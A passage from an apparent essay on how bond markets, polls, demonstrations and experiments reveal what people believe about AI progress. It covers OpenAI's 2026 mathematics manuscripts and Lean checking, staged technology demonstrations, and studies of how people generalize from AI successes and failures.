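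Polls show a similar change, but with a delay. In Pew's surveys, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in November 2021, 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and 52% in August 2023. Two weeks was probably too short for most people to have tried ChatGPT or read much about it. But by August the public had also heard about GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in March, and about an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. The polls can't separate these influences, and they measured concern about AI rather than how soon people expected it to advance.

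In the spring of 2022, after Google and DeepMind announced new models that the public could not use, the median date for a weak form of general AI moved several years closer on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. People who followed the research closely were therefore changing their timelines months before ChatGPT was released. Researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave earlier dates than those surveyed in 2022, though the survey had changed as well.

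#### Bond yields around model releases

Investors have money at stake, so their behavior may reveal beliefs they would not report in a poll. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT's in November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose bonds because AI news can move a technology company's share price merely by changing its expected profits. A government bond's yield, the annual return to an investor who buys it at the current price, depends more on expectations for the whole economy.

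Standard theory predicts that belief in transformative AI pushes up long-term yields. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in the future, or if they expect AI to kill everyone. If fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer higher interest.

Andrews and Farboodi found instead that long-term yields fell on average around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They had also found declines in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024.

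Bond yields move for many reasons, so the two economists tested whether randomly chosen dates would have produced equally large changes. They drew as many trading days from each calendar year as there had been releases that year, repeated this 5,000 times, and compared the results with those for the actual release dates. For a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, random dates seldom produced changes as large. The p-value, the chance of so extreme a result if releases had no effect, was 0.039 after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a window of 30 days on each side it was 0.132, which most economists would not count as significant. A second test kept the release dates and shifted the series of yields by up to 199 trading days. It gave weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.080 and 0.150, partly because it had to leave out releases after July 7, 2025.

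They also divided the releases by whether the median date in a Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier, as it did around 17 releases, or later, as it did around 13. The forecast used a demanding definition of general AI that included robotic abilities and an adversarial Turing test. Yields fell mainly around the 17, which suggests that investors were responding to news about AI progress. A fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 30 tosses nearly three times in ten, so on this count a new flagship model was hardly more likely to move the date earlier than later. A model can be better than its predecessor and still disappoint people who expected more. On some other questions, such as whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, even the 13 disappointing releases seem to have been mildly good news.

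The results show very little about ChatGPT in particular, because it was one of 30 releases, 16 of which came in 2025. Those 16 were so close together that their windows overlap, so a regression has to divide each day's change between them. Yields also began to fall before many of the releases, perhaps because outside testers sometimes had early access and news leaked. The early falls make it harder to tell what investors were reacting to.

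It is also unclear what the investors believed. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. It would be strange for good news about AI to make people expect slower growth. Other economists have suggested that the gains from AI go to wealthy people, who save most of them, and that these savings push yields down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents another explanation, developed with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary, good AI news improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Under either explanation, yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth.

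A follow-up by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), makes the pattern harder to interpret. Yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run and modify, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. The bond market seems to respond to model releases, but economists can't yet tell from this whether investors had changed their timelines for AI, or whether they had become more or less optimistic about the economy.

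### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, 2026

In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected that it would take until about 2054 for a machine to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but other people had already published the solutions it found, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, used "open" to mean only that he didn't know of a solution.

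On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A family might contain a main theorem, its consequences and an alternative proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's subscription service for demanding questions.

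One of the strongest results was a proof that restricted where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, a step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human author would have received an "instant Fields Medal," the best-known prize in mathematics.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats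 OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had caught it.

#### What a proof checker establishes

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. About 45% of the 722 included some Lean code. A small program called the kernel checks Lean proofs by applying fixed logical rules and rejecting any step that doesn't follow. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so they can compare results in case one has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how Lean was used to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read in full, but the organization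 that develops Lean ran the checker and announced full confidence in the result.

People still have to read the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example from Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A programmer might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempt to prove it. Accidentally stating an easier theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will correctly confirm a proof of the wrong theorem.

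The post counts 290 results with Lean code in the October release, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebraic problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more. There was a similar mismatch in the company's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, which it had published on September 8. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper.

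A checked proof is still far better evidence than a staged demonstration, because skeptics can check the proof themselves. A proof of an open problem is also valuable even if OpenAI chose the problem, because nobody had been able to solve it before.

Knowing that the proofs are correct is not enough to forecast the next advance. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI deserves credit for giving the number of attempts. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published in August, did not say how many attempts had failed, as Willison (2026) noticed. But OpenAI has not published the list of problems that the model failed to solve, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT argues that it should. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of mathematics remain difficult for the model.

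OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it published the prompts for only ten. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. A proof checker also can't show where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier-Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denied.

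#### How mathematicians reacted

The loudest arguments were about how OpenAI published the results. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. An independent advisory group, which OpenAI had consulted about how to publish, said the release was only the beginning of the work of understanding the results. A week earlier, the group had said it disapproved of companies testing closed models on hard open problems at all, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

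Many of the papers were also badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favorite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expected mathematicians to take a long time to accept the results.

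Few of these critics denied that the model could do important mathematics. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, posted ten days after the release, Buzzard and six other Lean specialists wrote that reactions ranged from excitement to frustration, but that AI had clearly become remarkably good at proving theorems, and they discussed how people should use this ability. After Deep Blue, critics had argued about what the victory meant for intelligence. In 2026 some people likewise asked whether the model was creative or had merely finished what human mathematicians had started, but more of the argument was about credit, secrecy and whether anyone would still understand new mathematics.

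These reactions come from people whom journalists chose to quote, or who chose to write. No one polled mathematicians with the same question just before and just after the release, so how much their expectations changed is unknown.

For people who had followed the field, much of the change had come earlier. In May, OpenAI's models had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, and in August the company had published the ten advances. In September it said it had resolved more than a hundred open problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had already told Sky News that AI had gone within the year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The October manuscripts showed everyone else how widely the ability extended across mathematics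 and how little each result cost. Outsiders still could not try the model, so they had only a number for its failures, although they knew its successes in great detail.

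## Studies of how demonstrations persuade

Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied demonstrations by attending them, interviewing the people who give them, and sometimes working for the companies involved. Most of this research concerns technology in general, and most of it predates ChatGPT. The researchers learned a lot about how demonstrators prepare and what they leave out, but seldom measured what audiences believed.

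### A train crash on television

Historians often start with the chemist Robert Boyle, who performed air-pump experiments before invited gentlemen in seventeenth-century England. Perriam explains in *Theatres of Failure* (2018) that this was a new way to establish knowledge, because philosophers had not previously been expected to show an audience their evidence.

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1988 that the public can easily mistake a rehearsed performance, which he called a display of virtuosity, for an experiment. The performers have practiced until they are confident of the result, whereas nobody is sure of an experiment's result in advance. Michael Faraday worked out his effects in the basement of the Royal Institution in London before he performed them in the lecture theater upstairs, so his audiences did not see the attempts that failed.

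Collins's main example was a train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy containers called flasks, and many people thought this was dangerous. On July 17, 1984, the board ran a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 miles an hour on live television, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. The flask did not release its contents. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, as saying that people who doubted this were "not going to be convinced by anything."

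The crash was one of a series of tests in which engineers also dropped and crushed flasks, so they had good reason to expect this one to survive. Greenpeace objected that the board had chosen favorable conditions. It said the locomotive had a relatively soft nose, some flasks in use were weaker, and workers had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might otherwise have dug into the ground. Specialists could debate how much these details mattered, but television viewers had no way to judge whether the crash was the worst possible accident, as it appeared to be.

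Collins objected that the board had presented a display as if it were an open test. He did not claim that the flasks were unsafe. The distinction between a display and a test is less sharp than he made it. The engineers also took measurements during the crash and compared it with the official safety tests, so the same event could be a display for the public and an experiment for specialists.

A failed demonstration can also mislead viewers. In December 1984, American officials crashed a remotely controlled airliner in the California desert to show that a fuel additive would prevent a fireball. The plane hit the ground at the wrong angle, and firefighters needed more than an hour to put out the flames. On film, the additive appeared to have failed, but some specialists thought it had reduced the fire.

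### Software demonstrations as theater

Wally Smith, who studies how people use computers, interviewed experienced demonstrators of business software and members of their audiences. Perriam explains that Smith borrowed an example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a salesman vacuums a householder's floor. Both know that he is showing how somebody would clean it rather than really cleaning it. Smith called the software demonstration a "theatre of use" because the demonstrator similarly acts the part of an employee doing a job.

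Software may work less smoothly in an employee's real job than in a demonstration. Smith found that demonstrators sometimes simulated or exaggerated functions. They could also follow a route through the program that happened to work well, and use their own credibility to make the product more convincing. An audience may therefore learn that the software can do something without learning whether ordinary employees could get it to do so.

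Catelijne Coopmans saw how demonstrations were prepared while working for a company that sold software for breast X-rays. According to Perriam, the staff sometimes changed a demonstration to hide that a feature did not exist yet or did not work well enough. They also showed less to visitors from rival companies to protect trade secrets, so gaps in a demonstration don't always mean that the company is hiding a weakness from buyers.

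Cornfeld did fieldwork at trade fairs and startup contests for *Stages of Technology* (2017). The drone maker Parrot spent two to three months preparing its show for an annual fair in Las Vegas, where its drones danced to music on a curtained stage. At the startup contests, investors rewarded polished presentations, although the contests were supposed to be about technology and finance. This could be reasonable, since founders who present well may also be better at finding customers, but it makes an audience's enthusiasm weaker evidence of how good the machine is.

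Audiences inside companies may have similar preferences. *Demo or Die* (2016), a study of how employees promote early digital products to colleagues, found that products were more likely to win support if people could personalize them.

### An actor falls over in Jerusalem

For *Demonstration Dynamics at a High-Tech Event*, Rosental (2023) observed a one-day technology summit in Jerusalem in 2020. More than 23,000 people registered for the summit, which an investment company organized to promote itself and the startups in its portfolio. Attendees were promised popcorn at a session called "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow."

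A startup in this session had developed a device that turned a home Wi-Fi box into a radar. A presenter asked for a strong round of applause, and the founder then talked over slides for almost five minutes. He said the device could locate people, count them, and tell whether they were walking, sitting down or slipping over. The demonstration came next and lasted 3 minutes and 9 seconds.

The stage held a sofa, the prototype and several screens. The founder introduced an actor as John, who was supposedly 80 but looked young. As John walked to the sofa, a red dot on one of the screens followed his position. The system reported that he had walked and sat down. The founder pointed out that the system had no camera and claimed it therefore did not invade John's privacy. He told the audience to expect "an interesting event."

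John got up to go to the bathroom and fell. The screens showed that he had stood up and fallen, then showed an alert on his son's phone and a call for an ambulance. The founder asked John whether he was all right and canceled the ambulance. John returned to the sofa, and the system detected that he had sat down. The founder spent the last three minutes on other uses, such as counting the people in front of a television for advertisers.

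The audience saw an actor fall once in a nearly empty space. Anyone buying the device for a parent would need to know how many real falls it misses, and how often it calls an ambulance for someone who has only dropped heavily onto a sofa. In Rosental's account of the presentation, the founder gave neither figure. He also said the radar could tell people from animals, but the demonstration included no animals.

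Rosental argues that demonstrations do more than persuade. At one event, where the organizers had arranged more than 1,000 private meetings in advance, demonstrations gave journalists something to film and investors a reason to talk to founders. An investor could doubt that the device worked and still want to meet the founder, so investment after a demonstration does not necessarily mean that the investors believed everything they saw.

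### How promises become binding

Sociologists of expectations study what promises about technology do before anyone knows whether they will come true. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) describes the field's central idea, Harro van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise a technology, and funders who find the promise credible give them money and time. Other people then make plans that depend on the promise. Eventually the funders require a result, which can fall far short of the promise if it is convincing enough to win another round of funding.

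Moore's law is a well-known example of an expectation that helped make itself come true. It held that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and chip companies planned their research around it because each expected its rivals to keep up. Researchers can also be held to promises they cannot fulfill, as the Georgetown machine translation researchers found when a government committee reviewed their work.

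The same discovery can lead to very different promises. Ulrike Felt compared how newspapers in four countries covered the new superconductors of the late 1980s, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers wrote mostly about technical details, even though one of the important discoveries came from IBM's laboratory in Zurich, while American newspapers wrote about future inventions and a race with Japan. Felt explained that physicists short of money wanted publicity, and that policy makers could use success stories to justify their spending. American universities also knew they needed public support. Her account contradicts the common view that careful scientists make modest claims and journalists inflate them.

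The cycle does not always work as van Lente described. Audétat notes that funders have dropped some technologies that produced results and kept paying for others that repeatedly failed to deliver. If a promise can lead to any of these outcomes, the theory is more useful for explaining cases afterward than for predicting them. Audétat suggests that popularity partly explains the difference, because funders find it harder to ignore a widely discussed promise, even when people discuss it out of fear.

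The thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) draws partly on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly held between 2017 and 2019. The specialists said hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than they could deliver. But many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds. Some adapted their proposals to whatever the government wanted to fund.

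These admissions are believable because the specialists had little to gain from making them. They also show why a researcher may promise more in print than he privately expects. A researcher who makes modest promises may lose funding to a bolder rival, so researchers may all exaggerate even if they would all prefer that nobody did. But 25 interviews can't show how common this is.

### The certainty trough

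In his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked who trusted the official figures for the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the figures knew the weaknesses of the tests and had some doubts. People who supported the missile program and used the figures but hadn't produced them were more certain. Opponents of the program and supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, were the least certain. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

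If AI follows this pattern, the people who train a model should trust it less than the managers who sell it. ELIZA fits, since its author thought much less of the program than some psychiatrists did. MacKenzie was writing about confidence in existing claims, so the pattern is consistent with the poll in which Anthropic's staff expected AI to run scientific studies much sooner than the public did, because an engineer can doubt this year's test results and still expect a much better model next year.

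MacKenzie's curve was a rough sketch not based on measurements, and the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later found exceptions to it among climate scientists. People who built computer models of the climate were sometimes worse at seeing the models' faults than colleagues who worked with observations. The builders had spent years on their models and often had to defend them to outsiders, so knowing the details did not always make them more skeptical.

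### First steps and wider abilities

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had organized the first conference on machine translation, became one of the field's main critics. In 1960 he imagined a child who looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. Readers know that "pen" here means an enclosure for children, because a toy box would not fit inside a writing pen. A translation program would need the same kind of general knowledge, and Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to try to give a machine so much of it.

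He also warned that going from being unable to do a task to doing it badly is usually much easier than going on to do it well. Hubert Dreyfus, who had attacked AI in his 1965 report for RAND, called ignoring this the first-step fallacy. He liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is making progress toward the moon.

The comparison works only if the method that produced the first step cannot produce the rest. Chess programs did advance from poor play to the world championship by searching faster and judging positions better. Hand-written translation rules never led to good general translation, but neural networks trained on huge amounts of text did, and current language models interpret the sentence about the pen correctly. Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his time but wrong that machines could not acquire the knowledge. Even a viewer who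 knows about the fallacy can't tell from one demonstration whether the method will keep improving, and several measurements over time are better evidence.

In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described a different mistake, confusing performance with competence. If a person looks at a photograph and says that people are playing Frisbee in a park, we can rightly assume that the person can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labeling programs of the time could produce the caption but not answer those questions.

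Current models can answer Brooks's questions easily, so his example no longer shows a limit of AI. It is still unsafe to infer from a model's success at one task that it will do well at another, because it may do badly at tasks people find easier. Experimenters have since measured how people generalize from an AI system's successes and failures.

### What the audience cannot see

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice hesitated like a person's, and Pichai told the audience that the calls were real. Gizmodo's *Pretty Much All Tech Demos Are Fake as Hell* explains why some listeners had doubts. Neither employee gave the name of the business when answering, and the news site Axios noticed none of the usual background noise of a salon or restaurant. Google might have edited the recordings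 for a good reason, but it did not answer Gizmodo's repeated questions.

Duplex did work, despite the suspicion that it did not. A month later Google let journalists answer calls from it. But in 2019 the company told the New York Times that people started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the machine started, so the machine handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). That was impressive for a new system, but nobody could have estimated that rate from two recordings of successful calls.

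A Google video from December 2023 was more misleading. It seemed to show the Gemini model watching a person's hands and chatting aloud about what it saw. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts, and someone had added the voice later. In one scene, the person silently makes three hand gestures and Gemini recognizes rock, paper, scissors. In the real test, the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they were part of a game. Google published the actual prompts in a separate article and admitted in the video's description that it had cut delays and shortened answers, but most viewers probably read neither.

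Recognizing a game from three selected pictures is easier than noticing it in continuous video. Still, a year later Google offered developers a version of Gemini that could talk with users about live video. When Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, the model on sale could not run the talking demonstration, so Apple used a machine with four times the memory, which customers could buy later that year. Both demonstrations misrepresented what the products could do at the time, but they were good forecasts. Google's early video for its Glass spectacles also misrepresented the product, and it showed abilities that Glass never came close to having.

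Showing only the best attempt can mislead an audience even if the recording is unedited. Suppose a system succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and its makers record 20 independent attempts and show the best. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A system that succeeds nine times in ten would almost certainly produce a success too, so the recording hardly helps viewers tell the two systems apart. If the makers instead announced a single attempt in advance, the better system would be nine times as likely to succeed. Viewers therefore need to know how many attempts the makers recorded, as well as whether the successful one was real.

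### Demonstrations that correct people's beliefs

Even a carefully selected success can refute the claim that no machine could do a task. Leon Dostert compared his translation program to the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk in 1903, but many Europeans did not believe the Wrights until Wilbur flew near Le Mans in August 1908. Although that flight lasted less than two minutes, French aviators who had called the brothers bluffers rightly changed their minds and apologized.

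Open trials can correct both excessive hope and excessive doubt. In March 2004, the military agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entrant went less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course of 132 miles. The organizers, not the builders, chose the route, and every failure was public. The second race showed that the first had been a poor guide to what was possible, but it did not show that a car could drive through a city, because the desert course had no ordinary traffic.

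Trials in ordinary use can reveal even more. Francisca Grommé studied a Dutch bus station that tested microphones designed to detect aggression. As Perriam recounts, the system sounded alarms for harmless noises, and staff who investigated them had less time to watch the security cameras. Staff eventually tampered with the equipment to quiet or disable it. The system had a similar purpose to the Wi-Fi radar in Jerusalem, but here the people who had to respond to false alarms could judge how often they occurred.

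Demonstrations can also fail by accident in front of an audience. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, mention Tesla's 2019 Cybertruck presentation, where the truck's supposedly bulletproof glass broke when a metal ball hit it. A live demonstration is better evidence than a video partly because it can fail in this way.

### What fieldwork can and cannot establish

Interviews and observation are good ways to find out how companies prepare demonstrations. Coopmans did not need a large sample to establish that employees sometimes conceal missing features, but measuring how often they do so would require studying many companies, including ones that researchers have considered too uninteresting to visit.

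The same methods are much weaker evidence of what the public believes. Eckel and colleagues write that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol alone shaped public awareness of what neural networks could do, but they cite no poll. In *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, Hong argues that AI contests and product launches keep redefining intelligence in ways that favor the newest machines and their owners, rather than gradually clarifying what machine intelligence is. That may describe some launches, but it fits mathematical proofs badly, because specialists can check a proof without accepting anyone's definition of intelligence.

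*AI Demonstrations as Phantasmagorias of the Early 21st Century* (Braguinski, 2022) compares AI demonstrations to ghost shows of around 1800, in which showmen moved a projector to make a specter seem to rush at the audience. The comparison is useful because in both cases people see an effect without seeing how it works. Braguinski also points out that small businesses ran the ghost shows, whereas some of the world's largest companies, which have an interest in public opinion about AI, pay for the AI demonstrations. However, the comparison may not explain how demonstrations persuade, because a person can enjoy a ghost show without believing in ghosts.

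In Goffman's example, a householder watching a demonstration knows that the salesman has come to sell a vacuum cleaner. He may discount the demonstration by the right amount, by too little, or by so much that he turns down a good machine. We can't tell which he has done by watching the salesman. People also reacted differently to Google's recording of Duplex calling a salon. The crowd at Google's conference roared, while other listeners wondered why they couldn't hear a hair dryer.

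## Experiments on what people infer from seeing AI perform

Experimenters know how often a system succeeds and choose what each person sees, so unlike fieldworkers at trade fairs, they can compare people's predictions with what the system does. But most of the systems in these experiments were language models from 2023 or earlier, which made many more mistakes than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how people generalize from what they see than of how wrong they are about AI today.

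### One ability or several

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

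Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they had themselves, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores corrected their estimates over the first four to six sets and changed them little after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

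Participants also expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, and assumed this much more strongly than they did for people. In fact, the real scores of the AI and the people varied across topics in nearly the same way. The researchers analyzed the estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a score depends on the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty. A model with a separate ability for each topic fit the estimates better than one with a single general ability, so participants noticed some strengths and weaknesses. When they saw a weak AI's first scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though they had been underestimating it at mathematics and video games.

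This assumption may have been reasonable at first, because an ordinary AI system might have had more even abilities than the one in the experiment. The researchers picked language models topic by topic to match the scores of real people, so "the AI" could be one model for cities and another for mathematics. But participants kept too much of the assumption after they had seen the scores.

Seeing an AI perform one task does not always change what people expect of it on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates.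 For example, seeing a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. The researchers therefore searched for pairs that did change people's minds, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People therefore seem to learn more from a failure than from a success, which is sensible if they expected success.

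Some of the inferences were wrong. Llama-2, a model from 2023, worked out which position a soccer player would hold after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it failed.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such mistakes can make a better model less useful, and give an example with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user asks the first model ten arithmetic questions and, assuming the second can do all mathematics, asks it ten questions in each of the three subjects. The first gets all ten right and the second gets 20 out of 30. Whether the second model is less useful to the user depends on how much harm its ten wrong answers do.

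The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using their trained model to estimate what people would expect of each. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of the answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. This is weak evidence that better models mislead cautious users more, because the gap is tiny and comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs.

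### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

A person who solves a hard mathematics problem can usually solve an easy one, and a person who fails an easy problem will probably fail a hard one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect the same of machines, a habit they call human projection.

Researchers gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test to adults online and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on those that people found hard as on those they found easy.

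Next, 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve particular problems, and another 222 made predictions about a randomly chosen person. More accurate predictions earned more money. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low. Those judging a person expected about 85% and 30%. Participants therefore relied on how hard the problems are for humans about half as much when judging ChatGPT as when judging a person.

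Each participant then saw one result on a different problem. A success raised expectations more if the problem was hard. Solving a problem that 87% of people failed raised expectations an estimated 13 percentage points more than solving one that only 7% failed. Failures lowered expectations more if the problem was easy, but each point of difficulty had about half the effect it had for successes. Participants were always revising a prediction about a hard problem, so these results don't directly show how success on a hard problem changes what people expect on an easy one.

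#### A worked example

Suppose a viewer thinks of an unfamiliar AI as a student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones. A weak student solves 70% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. The AI actually solves 66% of each kind.

Before seeing the AI work, the viewer expects it to solve an easy problem with a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 82.5%. The AI then solves a hard problem. A strong student would do this 70% of the time and a weak one 20%, so the viewer's estimate of the chance that the AI is "strong" rises from 50% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or about 78%. The probability the viewer gives to the AI solving an easy problem rises to 0.78 × 0.95 + 0.22 × 0.70, or about 89%.

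The viewer did the arithmetic correctly and the AI did solve the problem, but the viewer's estimate has moved further from the true 66%. A success on an easy problem would have raised the estimate less, to about 84%. If people solve 78% of easy problems, the viewer will prefer the AI for those problems and get 66 right answers out of 100 instead of 78.

A failure can mislead viewers in the other direction. If the AI had failed an easy problem, the chance that it was "strong" would have dropped to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 14%, and the viewer would have expected it to solve only 27% of hard problems, far below the true rate of 66%.

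#### Choosing between a person and an AI

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with these same true rates. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. In each of 60 rounds, 117 participants chose a person or the AI to solve a problem and then saw whether it was solved. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was a person for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

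Half the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan," with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. The other half saw it presented as a "black box." In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. Most people in both groups therefore learned that the AI was better at only one kind of problem, but they had seen far more results than a demonstration usually provides.

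In an earlier round with 309 participants, the researchers also found that fewer people chose the black box for everything, but they did not find that more people made the best choice. In the second round, they told participants which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. The finding that a less human presentation led to better choices therefore depends on 117 people who had this extra help.

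#### Strange mistakes

People also judge AI mistakes by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some saw answers that a person might have given after misreading the question, while others saw equally useless answers that no sensible person would have given. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. A reply about where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while a reply about baby food is a strange one.

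The strange mistakes lowered people's confidence more than the understandable ones did. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use Dewey, so the difference in actual use is much less certain. Most of Dewey's answers were good, and the researchers conclude that its strange mistakes were a poor guide to its overall quality.

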